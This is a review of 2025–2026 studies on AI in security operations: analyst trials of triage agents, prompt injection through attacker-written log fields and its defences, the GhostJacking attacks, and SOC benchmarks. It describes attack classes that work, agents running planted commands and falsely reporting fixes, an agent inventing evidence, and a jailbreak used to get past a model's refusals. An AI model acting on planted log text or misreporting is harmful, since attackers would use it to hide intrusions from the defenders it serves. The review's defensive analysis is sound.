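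Professionals may be less prone to automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that much of the evidence for the bias came from online workers with no stake in the task, and that it was much weaker, or absent, when experts did something close to their real work. SOC staff still worry about it, according to *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026).

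Four recent studies looked specifically at security analysts. Bono tested a Microsoft product that sorts suspicious emails reported by employees (*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, 2025). The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, tested an investigation tool from the vendor Dropzone AI (*Beyond the Hype*, 2025). Rajhans compared four ways of explaining an AI recommendation (*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, 2025). Banstola, Irving and colleagues built an agent for a university SOC and recorded how its analysts used it (*It is Not Yet Another Tool*, 2026).

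| | Phishing agent | Dropzone tool | Explanation styles | University SOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 167 outside analysts | 148 people in SOC and incident-response roles | 12 analysts and 12 graduate students | 6 analysts |
| Task | 25 reported emails each | 2 escalated alerts each | 16 simulated alerts each | 108 real tickets in all |
| Ground truth | Expert graders | Model answers from experts | Two senior analysts | None independent of the users |
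| Funding | Microsoft, which makes the agent | Dropzone supported the project | None stated; the author works for Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor | US National Science Foundation and Office of Naval Research |
| Wrong AI advice | Two planted errors per analyst | None reported | No separate result | A few errors came to light |

None of the four reports an attacker who tried to mislead the AI.

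### The phishing trial

A large organisation may receive hundreds or thousands of reported emails a week. Each report works like an alert. Most of the emails are harmless, and in a random sample from Microsoft's live operations, about 12% were malicious. The agent judges each email malicious or harmless and writes a short justification.

Bono started with 93 emails that Microsoft employees had reported, of which expert graders judged 82 harmless and 11 malicious. Each participant sorted 25 emails using screenshots, message text, lists of links and attachments that had been made safe. A control group of 52 received the emails in random order. Another 56 saw the agent's verdicts and justifications, with the emails it classified as malicious placed first. The remaining 59 had the same reordered queue but saw no verdicts and did not know that an agent had arranged it.

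The agent had classified all 93 emails correctly, so Bono planted errors for analysts to catch. Each queue held four malicious and 19 harmless emails with correct verdicts, one malicious email with a false "harmless" verdict, and one harmless email with a false "malicious" verdict. For a false "harmless" verdict on a fake Microsoft 365 message, for example, Bono reused the justification for a genuine one. These errors gave the agent a precision and recall of 80%, close to Microsoft's internal measurements on large samples. Bono told the analysts who saw the verdicts that "malicious" was right about 80% of the time and "harmless" about 95%.

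With the agent, analysts found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. They read the whole queue in the trial, but Bono calculated the gain as if they had read only the emails flagged as malicious, using their answers and times on those emails. Analysts using the real product would read only the flagged emails, because it closes the others itself.

| Agent's precision and recall | Malicious emails in the queue | Gain in attacks found per minute | Share of gain from closing "harmless" emails | Share from verdicts and explanations |
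|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11.8% | 6.5 times | 83% | 17% |
| 80% | 11.8% | 5.0 times | 78% | 22% |
| 100% | 20% | 4.0 times | 87% | 13% |
| 80% | 20% | 3.1 times | 83% | 17% |

Most of the gain comes from opening fewer emails. If 11.8% of emails are malicious and the agent is perfect, analysts have to open only one in 8.5. To separate this effect from that of the verdicts, Bono applied the same calculation to the group that had the reordered queue without verdicts. Reordering alone saves little time if analysts still read every email. The group with verdicts took about 50 minutes over the full queue and the control group about 57, a difference that could easily be chance. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the verdicts from that of their explanations, because the same analysts saw both. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable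 ML Methods* (2022) describes an earlier experiment with fraud analysts in which a model's scores sped up decisions but explanations added no further benefit.

The advertised 77% improvement in accuracy refers to the F1 score, which rose from 0.53 to 0.93. Much of this rise also follows from the set-up, because when a perfect agent closes all the harmless mail, every email left is malicious and precision is 1 whatever the analysts do. In the control group, precision was 0.42, so more than half of the emails that analysts called malicious were harmless. Recall depends more on the analysts, and it rose from 79% to 88%.

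With the 80% agent, recall was 70%. After adjustment for the analysts' experience, recall was four percentage points lower than in the control group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Bono concludes that the gain in productivity does not reduce protection, but this goes too far because, based on the published significance level, the true effect could be anything from a loss of about 15 points to a gain of about 8. Bono had suggested three points as an example of an acceptable change, and the trial was too small to establish that the effect was within that margin.

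### Wrong "harmless" verdicts

Whether analysts caught the agent's mistakes depended on which way it was wrong.

| Agent's verdict | Analysts who saw it and judged the email wrongly | Control analysts who judged it wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Correct "malicious" | 12% | 18% |
| False "malicious" | 54% | 48% |
| Correct "harmless" | 14% | 35% |
| False "harmless" | 46% | 17% |

Analysts did not automatically accept the agent's "malicious" verdicts. They accepted 54% of the false ones, but control analysts, who saw no verdict, were wrong about the same emails almost as often. Analysts with the agent also spent 53% longer on malicious emails. These results are encouraging, but each analyst saw only one false "malicious" verdict, and the true difference in error rates between the groups could be as large as 25 percentage points.

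False "harmless" verdicts had a much stronger effect. About 26 of the 56 analysts who saw one (46%) missed the attack, compared with about 9 of 52 (17%) in the control group. A gap this large would rarely arise by chance.

In October 2026, an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск* (Antipov, 2026), reported that analysts told "safe" missed three times as many attacks as those working unaided. This claim probably comes from Bono's trial, where the ratio was 2.7, but only for attacks that the agent had called harmless. Across all five malicious emails in each queue, analysts with the verdicts missed about 19% and the control group about 18%. The verdicts changed which attacks analysts missed more than how many. For an attacker who can reliably get a "harmless" verdict, the relevant miss rate is the 46%, not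 the average.

The order of the emails may explain some of the gap. Analysts with the agent always saw the attack it had wrongly labelled "harmless" in sixth place or later, among 19 emails that really were harmless, while control analysts could see the same attack anywhere in the queue. Error rates for the group with the reordered queue and no verdicts could have shown whether order mattered, but the paper does not report them.

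The analysts also had good reason to trust the agent. A correctly identified malicious email earned four points and a harmless one earned one point, and pay depended on both score and speed. If $p$ is the chance that an email is malicious, calling it malicious pays only when

$$4p>1-p \quad\Rightarrow\quad p>0.2$$

A "harmless" verdict was wrong 5% of the time, so accepting it made sense unless the email looked suspicious. Someone who accepted all 20 "harmless" verdicts without reading the emails would have scored 19 of the 23 points for those emails. The analysts who saw the verdicts averaged about 18.5 points, and the control group averaged about 15.7.

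In a real SOC, a missed attack may cost far more than four false alarms. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, use the general form of this rule. If a missed attack costs $C_{FN}$ and a false alarm $C_{FP}$, an alert is worth escalating when its probability of being an attack is at least

$$t^*=\frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

At a cost ratio of 10 to 1, the threshold is 9.1%. Above 19 to 1, it falls below 5%, and even an average email that the agent labelled harmless would be worth checking again. Chowdhury and Tanvir also found that misleading confidence scores led to more missed attacks, but only in a simulation that relied on assumptions about how analysts would react to the scores.

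### Nobody reviews what the agent closes

Microsoft's product automatically closes the emails it judges harmless, so in practice no analyst can catch a false "harmless" verdict. Bono defends this design on the grounds that analysts tend to agree with such verdicts, so having them read these emails would add little protection. But analysts who saw a false "harmless" verdict still caught the attack 54% of the time.

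Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, 119 of them malicious, and the agent has 80% precision and 80% recall. The trial's error rates suggest the following results.

| Procedure | Emails that analysts read | Malicious emails found |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts work without the agent | 1,000 | 94 to 98 |
| Analysts read everything and see the verdicts | 1,000 | about 97 |
| The agent closes "harmless" emails and analysts read the rest | about 119 | about 84 |

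The top row gives a range because the paper reports two slightly different figures for the control group's recall. In the bottom row, the agent closes 24 malicious emails unread and analysts misjudge another 11. Automatic closure reduces reading by 88% but misses about 13 more attacks than if analysts read everything with the verdicts in view. That could still be worthwhile. As Bono notes, organisations may have found too few attacks per hour to assign scarce staff to reported emails at all, and finding 84 is much better than finding none.

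A SOC could recover some of the loss by having analysts check a sample of the alerts the agent closes, if they do not see its verdict first. In the trial, analysts caught 83% of the wrongly cleared attacks without the verdict and 54% with it. If Sophos's analysts saw AACT's scores during their checks and also caught only 54% of its errors, the true rate of wrongly closed alerts would be about 2.5%, not 1.36%. This is a rough guess because reported emails differ from SOC alerts, but hiding the score during such checks would be an easy precaution.

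Bono's planted errors also differ from those of a real agent. Bono could assign a false verdict to any of the malicious emails but one, including obvious ones, whereas a real agent probably fails more often on emails that would also fool a person. The borrowed justifications were also generic, and an attacker who plants text for the agent to read might get it to write a more convincing one, tailored to the email.

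### Help with escalated alerts

In the Cloud Security Alliance study, each participant investigated two alerts. One concerned unauthorised access to a storage bucket at Amazon Web Services, and the other concerned a series of failed logins to Microsoft Entra, which manages user accounts. The organisers randomly assigned participants to use Dropzone's tool or conventional security software. An answer counted as accurate if it correctly identified whether the case needed further action.

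In Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025), analysts were 97% accurate with the tool and 68% without it on the storage alert, and 85% and 63% on the login alert. The advertised improvement of "22–29%" is therefore in percentage points. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives 86% and 81% for analysts without the tool, which do not fit the advertised range. Analysts with the tool were 45% faster on the storage alert and 61% faster on the login alert.

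Because analysts were randomly assigned, the tool probably caused these large gains. But the gains are weak evidence about over-reliance. If the tool was right about both alerts, an analyst who copied its answers without thinking would have scored 100%. About 15% of the analysts with the tool got the login alert wrong, and the accuracy figures do not show how many of them the tool misled and how many ignored good advice.

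Both groups rated their confidence at 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4, but the analysts without the tool got about a third of their answers wrong. Confidence was evidently a poor guide to accuracy in this study, so the ratings could not have revealed misplaced trust in the tool. Virtualization Review nevertheless treats them as evidence against over-reliance.

The claim that the tool protects against fatigue is also weak. The organisers counted how many of seven expected steps each investigation covered. Between the first alert and the second, this count fell by 29% without the tool and by 16% with it. Two alerts are unlikely to tire an analyst, and the second may have been harder to investigate thoroughly.

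Both alerts had already passed triage, so the study did not cover the triage decision, where wrongful closures occur. Dropzone AI promotes the results as independent evidence and says its product also automates first-line triage. According to a Cloud Security Alliance press release (2025), Dropzone is a corporate member that supports the project but has no influence on the content of its research.

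### Do explanations help analysts disagree?

Rajhans tested whether better explanations help analysts spot wrong AI verdicts instead of following them. Participants used a mock SIEM screen that showed an AI recommendation beside each alert. With each style of explanation, they classified four alerts as real threats, benign anomalies or false positives.

| Explanation | Accuracy | Time per alert | Reported workload (0 to 100) |
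|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 seconds | 37.5 |
| Two or three sentences of reasoning | 71% | 16.7 seconds | 42.1 |
| What would change the recommendation | 78% | 21.2 seconds | 58.3 |
| Confidence bar with optional reasoning | 82% | 19.1 seconds | 49.6 |

An explanation in the third style might be that the alert would have had a lower priority if the source address had not been on a list of known threats. Sometimes the analyst could also move a slider and watch the recommendation change. This took more effort than reading a few sentences, but participants liked being able to test the AI's logic against their own. Novices sometimes uncritically accepted written reasoning, which is how Microsoft's agent explains its verdicts.

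The differences in accuracy are large for a study with only 96 decisions per style. Their implications for over-reliance are unclear because Rajhans does not report accuracy separately for wrong recommendations. A better score could mean that participants rejected bad advice more often or that they followed good advice more often. Participants changed their first judgement in 12% of cases with the bar alone and in 23% with the bar and optional reasoning, but these figures include changes from right answers to wrong ones. Every participant had AI advice on every alert, so the study cannot show whether any style is better than no advice.

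### An agent in a working centre

The university study followed analysts doing their ordinary work. Two doctoral students joined the SOC as tier 1 analysts for 14 months and built an agent that looks up addresses, searches the logs and drafts a report. The agent can read data but cannot close tickets or change anything. Between late April and the end of July 2026, six of the centre's more experienced analysts used it on 108 tickets they chose. They reused at least part of its text in 91% of their final reports but agreed with its verdict in only 67% of cases.

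| Agent's draft verdict | Tickets | Analysts' final verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 benign |
| Uncertain | 40 | 26 benign, 12 uncertain, 2 malicious |
| Malicious | 30 | 22 malicious, 1 uncertain, 7 benign |

Analysts overruled some of the agent's "malicious" and "uncertain" verdicts but none of its 38 "benign" verdicts, the kind that could hide an attack. Banstola and colleagues think the analysts' willingness to overrule the agent eases the concern about excessive trust, but it does so only for the "malicious" and "uncertain" verdicts. Real attacks are so rare that all 38 "benign" verdicts may well have been correct, though nobody outside the process rechecked the tickets. If all were correct, the study could not test whether analysts would have caught a wrong one.

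Analysts were reluctant to rely on the agent until it began attaching screenshots of the pages it had consulted. They used it on three tickets in the four weeks before that change and on 105 afterwards. The model could write only text, so a screenshot was good evidence that a lookup result was genuine. However, screenshots could not show that the agent had skipped a search it should have made. In one report the agent invented a suspicious web address that looked like a real finding, and the analyst discovered this only by asking where it had come from. Analysts sent the agent follow-up messages on only 17 of the 108 tickets.

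Analysts often had information that the agent lacked. Fifteen of the "uncertain" tickets that they closed as benign came from the same alert, about a type of network tunnel that students on this campus commonly set up. On 26 tickets, analysts deleted the agent's statement of uncertainty before filing the report. Each deletion may have been justified, but a model later trained on these reports would learn from verdicts that omit the agent's uncertainty.

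The researchers expect some of the analysts' caution came from using an experimental tool at their own risk, and trust could change if a SOC officially adopted it. In the final two weeks, one analyst told them, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

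## Spring and summer 2026: instructions planted in logs

During 2026, several researchers tested language models that read logs against prompt injection, in which an attacker, absent from those four studies, plants instructions in the logs.

### Why logs are easy to reach

A web server typically records the web address each visitor requests and the name of the visitor's browser. A login service records the user name from a failed attempt. The visitor chooses all of this text, so an attacker can put a sentence into the logs without an account or access to the internal network. Blocking the request does not keep the sentence out of the logs, because defenders want a record of what they blocked.

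Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, point out that a SOC already logs an attacker's traffic, and that a single request can contain both the attack and the text meant to hide it. By contrast, someone who plants text in a document or on a web page has to wait for a user to retrieve it.

A language model receives its operator's instructions and the log as one sequence of text. The operator can mark where the log begins and ends, but the model may still follow an instruction inside it. Deleting every field an outsider could have written is hardly practical in triage, because those fields often hold the evidence of the attack.

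In September 2025, the security company LevelBlue published proofs of concept against three services that summarise logs. It later revealed that one vendor was Microsoft, which had decided the problem did not need immediate fixing.

### Four kinds of planted text

Pandey and Bhujang tested gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model released in July 2024 and therefore almost two years old at the time. They generated 200 artificial logs for each condition, 120 malicious and 80 benign. In each malicious log, they added text to one field that an outside attacker could control. The text belonged to one of four classes:

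- a direct command to ignore earlier instructions
- a false claim of authority, such as a note that appears to come from the SOC's own staff
- an imitation of the log's structure, such as a fake end of the log followed by a verdict
- a command made to look like encoded data.

The model had to classify the log, summarise it or recommend a response. An attack succeeded if the model classified the malicious log as benign, recommended doing nothing, or wrote a summary that left out the malicious activity, played it down or wrongly called it harmless.

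Direct commands never changed a classification, and they spoiled at most 15% of summaries. Commands disguised as encoded data failed in every condition. These failures show that the model could recognise the attacks in these logs, so its mistakes in other conditions were probably due to the planted text.

The other two classes worked much better. The table gives their success rates without defences and with each of three defences.

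| Defence | False authority: classification | False authority: summary | False authority: response | Imitated structure: classification | Imitated structure: summary | Imitated structure: response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 49% | 34% | 17% | 96% | 39% |
| Field marking | 15% | 44% | 11% | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Field marking and input filtering | 22% | 35% | 21% | 22% | 27% | 8% |
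| Field marking and constrained output | 33% | 24% | 20% | 16% | 38% | 10% |

Summaries were the easiest to spoil. Unlike a classifier, which has to choose a label, a summary can mislead by omission. Pandey and Bhujang found that none of the undefended summaries spoiled by imitated structure carried an explicit "benign" label, so software that searched for that label would have missed them all. This is a concern because summarisation is among the most promising uses of language models in SOCs, according to survey research cited in the Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel*.

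Sampling error for most of these rates is at most about nine percentage points. The actual uncertainty is larger because software generated the logs from a few attack templates, so the 120 malicious logs in each condition resembled one another. The generated logs also lacked the cut-off fields and odd formatting of real logs, which could help or hinder an attacker.

### How much the defences helped

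Field marking puts each value between tags and tells the model that everything inside them is untrusted data. Input filtering replaces phrases that look like instructions before the model sees them. Constrained output converts the model's answer into one of a few permitted labels or sentences. The attack success rate, averaged over all tasks and attack classes, was 26.6% without defences, 17.3% with field marking alone, 13.2% with field marking and input filtering, and 11.8% with field marking and constrained output.

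These averages understate the threat because half the attacks counted belong to the two classes that almost never worked. An attacker who knew this would use only the other two. If we count only the more successful class for each task, the average success rate is 68% without defences, 43% with field marking, 26% with filtering and 30% with constrained output. Pandey and Bhujang call constrained output their strongest defence, but filtering did slightly better by this measure.

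Adding constrained output to field marking made one attack more effective. False claims of authority suppressed 15% of malicious logs with field marking alone and 33% with both defences. Pandey and Bhujang argue that the constraint applies only after the model has read the false claim, and that restricting the choice of answers then tips more decisions towards "benign". This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. They also did not try filtering and constrained output together.

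Direct commands spoiled 5% of summaries with field marking alone and 15% once the filter was added. The filter may sometimes have removed text that would have helped the model detect the planted instructions.

It may be better to use the filter as an alarm. Text in a browser name that purports to come from the SOC's administrator is good evidence of an attack, so a deterministic policy (a fixed rule outside the model) could escalate any alert that contains such text. Attackers could exploit the rule to flood analysts with escalations, and it would miss a plausible false explanation that contains no instruction. It would also depend on recognising the planted text, which commercial filters did badly in a test of cloud logs described below.

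*The Dark Side of Autonomy* reports better results from asking the model for a strict format from the start. Nakajima (2026), of the Japanese IT company NTT DATA, tested agents that investigate a compromised computer through Velociraptor, a tool for collecting evidence from many machines. The attacker planted text in a scheduled task and formatted it to look like the end of the tool's result, so that the agent would report no threat.

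Nakajima tested the attack on four models from 2025 with four wordings of the analyst's request, 50 times each. With a detailed request for a fixed set of fields, the attack worked 12% of the time on gpt-oss-120B and never on Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. With two looser requests, it worked every time on Qwen3-235B.

The strict format may only partly explain the result. The detailed request also told the agent which signs of an attack to look for, and its sample answer described a suspicious task with 85% confidence. An agent that copied this answer would have scored perfectly. Results for harmless computers would have exposed such an agent, but Nakajima's slides give none. Similarly, Pandey and Bhujang's tables don't show how many of the 80 benign logs the model misjudged under each defence.

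Another defence is to have a second model check the first. *NetInjectBench* (2026), a test of agents that manage computer networks, included a second model call that judged the proposed action without seeing the untrusted text. Defences that relied only on prompts or models reduced unsafe actions but did not eliminate them.

### A simulated analyst that got it wrong

Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated analyst, a program that others could run without paying for a real model. They calibrated it to published findings on prompt injection. It predicted that, without defences, direct commands would suppress 92% of malicious logs, but none of these commands worked on the real model.

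The program's fixed assumptions came from older studies, in which direct commands were among the strongest attacks. They do not account for developers having since trained models to resist such commands. For imitated structure in undefended summaries, the program predicted 95%, close to the actual 96%, but it underestimated how well this attack would work against the defences.

The simulation's predictions were off by an average of 30 percentage points for classification, 27 for summaries and 22 for recommended responses. Predicting complete failure for every attack would have given errors of 13, 26 and 13 points. Pandey and Bhujang recommend using such simulations only to generate hypotheses. Their own results with gpt-4o-mini could go out of date in the same way.

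### Why another study found 83%

In July 2026, *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presented LogInject, a much larger benchmark of 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of them containing planted text. Attacks on three models succeeded 83.4% of the time on average, and up to 88.2%, compared with Pandey and Bhujang's average of 26.6% without defences.

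Much of the gap could come from the choice of attacks. Without the two attack classes that almost never worked, Pandey and Bhujang's average success rate rises from 27% to 51%. For summaries alone, it is 73%. If LogInject contained mostly effective attacks and many summarisation tasks, the two studies' results would be fairly close.

Besides trying to hide attacks, LogInject's attackers tried to create false alarms, extract information and take over the model's output. Some of these goals may be easier than hiding an attack. For example, a model may raise a false alarm just by being too cautious, whereas it has to disregard evidence to call an attack harmless.

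Differences in scoring could matter even more. Undefended summaries with imitated structure had a success rate of 0% if only an explicit "benign" label counted and 96% under the broader definition. The LogInject abstract does not define success. It also describes the models only as "production" models, without names or ages, so readers cannot tell which generation of models the result applies to.

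The success rates with defences are closer, at 8.4% for LogInject and 11.8% for Pandey and Bhujang, though this is partly a coincidence. Karanjai and colleagues cut the success rate by 90.4% by combining filtering, stronger prompts and output checks. Pandey and Bhujang's most effective combination cut it by an average of 56%. A 90.4% cut that leaves 8.4% implies a starting rate of about 87.5%, so the LogInject figure probably describes the most vulnerable model rather than the average of the three.

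Karanjai and colleagues also split planted text across several log entries, so that no single entry contained the whole instruction. The attack succeeded 76.4% of the time. A filter that examines one entry at a time can miss it, while a model that reads the entries together can reassemble the instruction.

### Agents that can run commands

Some agents can repair faults as well as summarise logs, so misleading them can do more than produce a bad summary. In *LogJack*, Harsh Shah (2026) tested eight models on 9 and 10 April 2026 as agents for fixing faults in cloud systems. The agents could read logs and issue commands, but the test software intercepted the commands before they did any harm. Shah wrote 32 attacks and 10 harmless controls and ran each five times on every model.

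| Model | Released | Ran the planted command | Ran any dangerous command | Ran a dangerous command on harmless logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 86% | 99% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 54% | 88% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 53% | 63% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | February 2026 | 33% | 41% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 | December 2025 | 16% | 58% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 12% | 43% | 0% |
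| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 9% | 16% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 0% | 19% | 0% |

The three oldest models ran the planted command more than half the time, and the five released since December 2025 did so in a third of trials or fewer. Newer models seem to resist this kind of attack better, although the models also differ in developer and size.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command, but it issued other dangerous commands in 19% of the attack trials and in none of the 50 harmless ones, so the planted text may still have influenced it. Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands about as often on harmless logs as on poisoned ones. It detected the attack in 80% of trials but still ran the planted command in 9%. Shah identified dangerous commands by matching text patterns and did not check how accurate the patterns were.

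As in Pandey and Bhujang's test, blunt instructions succeeded less often than text that fitted its surroundings. GPT-4o rejected one obvious attack all five times but followed one disguised as a reference to the company's repair procedures all five times.

The disguise also worked on filters sold or published to detect prompt injection. Microsoft's filter caught one of the 32 attacks and Google's caught none, although both detected the same text when Shah removed the surrounding log format. Google told Shah that its reward programme did not cover such bypasses.

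Shah got better results by telling the agents to report their findings and not to carry out any fixes. Seven of the eight models then ran the planted command in 2% of trials or fewer, but Llama 3.3 70B still ran it in 30%. Removing the tools for running commands would have prevented this completely, and Shah recommends giving agents as few tools as possible.

That solves only part of the problem for triage, where the agent's verdict can itself close an alert. Nakajima found that a restricted Velociraptor account blocked the attacks that ran commands but not those that hid evidence or directed suspicion at a harmless program.

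### The GhostJacking attacks

In August 2026, the Israeli startup Tenet demonstrated a set of attacks called GhostJacking at DEF CON 34, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. Tenet sells protection against rogue AI agents, so it has an interest in publicising the danger. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* describes attacks through three widely used services, Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry. Cloudflare filters web traffic, while Datadog and Sentry collect reports of software faults.

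In the Cloudflare attack, the attacker sends a request with text in the browser-name field that looks like a finding from a security scanner. The firewall correctly blocks the request and logs it word for word. When an analyst asks an agent to review the blocked request, the agent tries to fix the supposed problem by pointing the company's web address at a server the attacker controls, then reports the problem as resolved.

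This worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* identifies the underlying model as Claude Sonnet 4.6, released six months earlier. In LogJack, the same model had run no planted commands in 160 trials.

The results are compatible. Shah used 32 attacks written in advance, so the score of zero covers only those attacks in that setting, while Tenet needed to find just one that worked. The goal and the agent's tools also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of better wording. If the nine successes came from only ten attempts, the true success rate could be as low as about 56%, still far from zero.

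Tenet also had one AI session write attacks against another. The attacking session learned more from each refusal about what wording the target would accept, until an attack succeeded. This made the attacker adaptive, unlike those in LogJack and in Pandey and Bhujang's experiment. A real intruder would rarely see a SOC agent's refusals but could practise on a copy of the same product.

The Sentry attack shows how planted text can gain credibility as it passes between agents. Sentry's agent, Seer, reads a fake fault report and adopts the proposed fix as its own conclusion. A coding agent that trusts Seer then runs the attacker's code. Triage systems such as CORTEX, which divide the work among several agents, could have the same weakness if one agent accepts another's findings without checking where they came from.

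The number of exposed organisations is less clear. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026) reports that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable, but the supporting figures count all those that use Cloudflare (42%) or Datadog (48%), whether or not they have connected an agent with permission to make changes. SC Media reports that Tenet found at least 48 organisations with a potentially vulnerable Cloudflare set-up, including six confirmed Fortune 500 companies.

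Tenet reported the attacks to the three vendors in June. According to its researchers, the vendors fixed what they could but acknowledged they could not solve the underlying problem on their side. Tenet recommends blocking agents' outbound connections by default and requiring a person to approve every command. Approval is a reasonable safeguard against a changed web address, which an analyst can see, but a weaker one against a false "harmless" verdict. Nearly half of the analysts who saw such a verdict in Microsoft's phishing trial missed the attack.

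### Production systems and real intrusions

Most of these tests gave the planted text directly to the model or agent. In a working SOC, other software may shorten the text, convert it or drop the field before an agent reads it. At DEF CON 34, Seymour, of Salesforce, presented *Poisoning the SOC*, a study of this step in a real company's systems. Seymour listed the attacker-controlled fields that survive entry into a production SIEM, then tested whether text in each one reaches and influences the agents. The published abstract names no models and gives no success rates to compare with the laboratory results.

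Another DEF CON poster, *The Weight of Evidence* by Wilson of Microsoft, is specifically about triage agents. Wilson built a representative agent and sorted the ways of tampering with its evidence into four types. Wilson argues that such agents cannot reliably distinguish evidence from instructions.

There is little evidence of such attacks in real intrusions. PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* (2026) states that all the reported GhostJacking attacks were controlled laboratory tests. Nakajima cites a malware sample, described by the security firm Check Point in 2025, that contained text telling an AI system to report no malware, but the sample does not show that this text ever deceived a SOC. Shah mentions an attacker who planted destructive instructions in an extension for Amazon's coding assistant, but those instructions were in the software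 itself, not in a log.

The lack of reported cases is only mildly reassuring, because a successful attack of this kind could leave no trace except a closed alert. To look for past attempts, a SOC could search its stored logs, including those linked to closed alerts, for text addressed to an analyst or an AI system.

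## Summer and autumn 2026: testing language models as first-line analysts

A language-model agent can investigate badly and close an alert about a real attack, even when nobody has planted text to mislead it. Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 measure how well models do security analysts' work, but most leave out a large part of triage, which is working out what to look up when starting from only an alert.

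### Four benchmarks with part of the job

*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) uses multiple-choice questions about threat-intelligence reports and about logs of malicious programs run on an isolated test machine. A model gets credit for a question only if it picks every correct option and no wrong one. Models from 2025 scored 23% to 34% on the malware questions. The benchmark does not include alerts for the model to close or escalate.

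*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a database with 57 tables of security logs from a fictional company that had suffered eight simulated attacks. Each question starts from one alert, and the agent has to write database queries to find a detail from another alert in the same attack. This is closer to what an analyst does, but the agent can infer from the question that there is something to find.

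*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on both investigation and triage. Its benchmark, SIABench, contains 25 incidents to investigate and 135 alerts to judge, 55 of them real. Each alert comes with a recording of network traffic. GPT-5 missed three of the real alerts and raised no false alarms, while the much smaller GPT-4o-mini wrongly flagged 34 of the 80 false ones. The researchers had to use a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safety rules, because GPT-5 otherwise stopped some tasks with policy errors. The task was also easier than triage in a SOC, because many of the false alerts came with entirely harmless traffic, so a model could judge the recording as a whole without working out what had caused the alert.

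*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on operating-system logs. Its benchmark, AuditBench, has 51 scenarios and four tasks. In three of the tasks, the model looks for signs that an intruder secured lasting access, moved to another machine or took data out. The fourth is alert triage, with ten attack scenarios and 15 harmless ones. Five of the harmless ones are built around false alarms from a research detector. The software splits long logs into chunks of 400 lines, and the model judges each chunk separately.

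| Model | Attack scenarios caught | Harmless chunks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7 of 10 | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 10 of 10 | 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10 of 10 | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 10 | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 of 10 | 81% |

The two columns count different things, because a model catches an attack if it flags any chunk of the scenario, while each harmless chunk it flags is a separate false alarm. Nine of the ten attack scenarios have at least three chunks. A model that flagged 80% of chunks at random would catch each of these nine more than 99% of the time, so the Gemini models' perfect scores are little evidence that they recognised the attacks.

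The number of harmless alerts an analyst would have to read is also unclear. In the ten harmless scenarios from DARPA data, GPT-5 flagged 12 of 145 chunks. These 12 could all belong to one scenario or be spread over all ten, so the false-alarm rate per alert could be anything from 10% to 100%. Anand and colleagues also note that none of their attacks is designed to evade a language model.

### ALERT-BENCH and five ways to investigate

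In October 2026, Tsegai and colleagues published ALERT-BENCH, which covers the whole first-line decision. The agent receives only one alert and has to find any further evidence itself.

The logs come from AIT, the public collection of simulated company networks that Turcotte and colleagues also used to test AACT. Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of one recording, in time order, into a live installation of Wazuh, an open-source SIEM. An alert counts as an attack if it matches an event that the dataset's creators marked as part of the intrusion. All other alerts count as benign. The agent never sees these labels. It can fetch alerts by rule, machine and time, search for an address or a username, count alerts, and look for spikes or rare combinations.

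The test sample contains 225 attack alerts and 1,022 benign ones. Tsegai and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 on all of them, using five common ways of organising a model's reasoning. Some counts in the table are derived from their published scores.

| Approach | How the agent works | Attack alerts missed | Benign alerts escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then gives a verdict | 91 (40.4%) | 1 |
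| ReAct | Uses each result to choose the next search | 116 (51.6%) | 15 |
| Self-Consistency | Runs ReAct three times and takes a majority vote | 122 (54.2%) | 3 |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict | 115 (51.1%) | 65 |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers checking questions | 158 (70.2%) | 69 |

Direct-Prompt, the simplest approach, did best and used the fewest tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). It used about 5,100 per alert, compared with about 33,400 for Chain-of-Verification.

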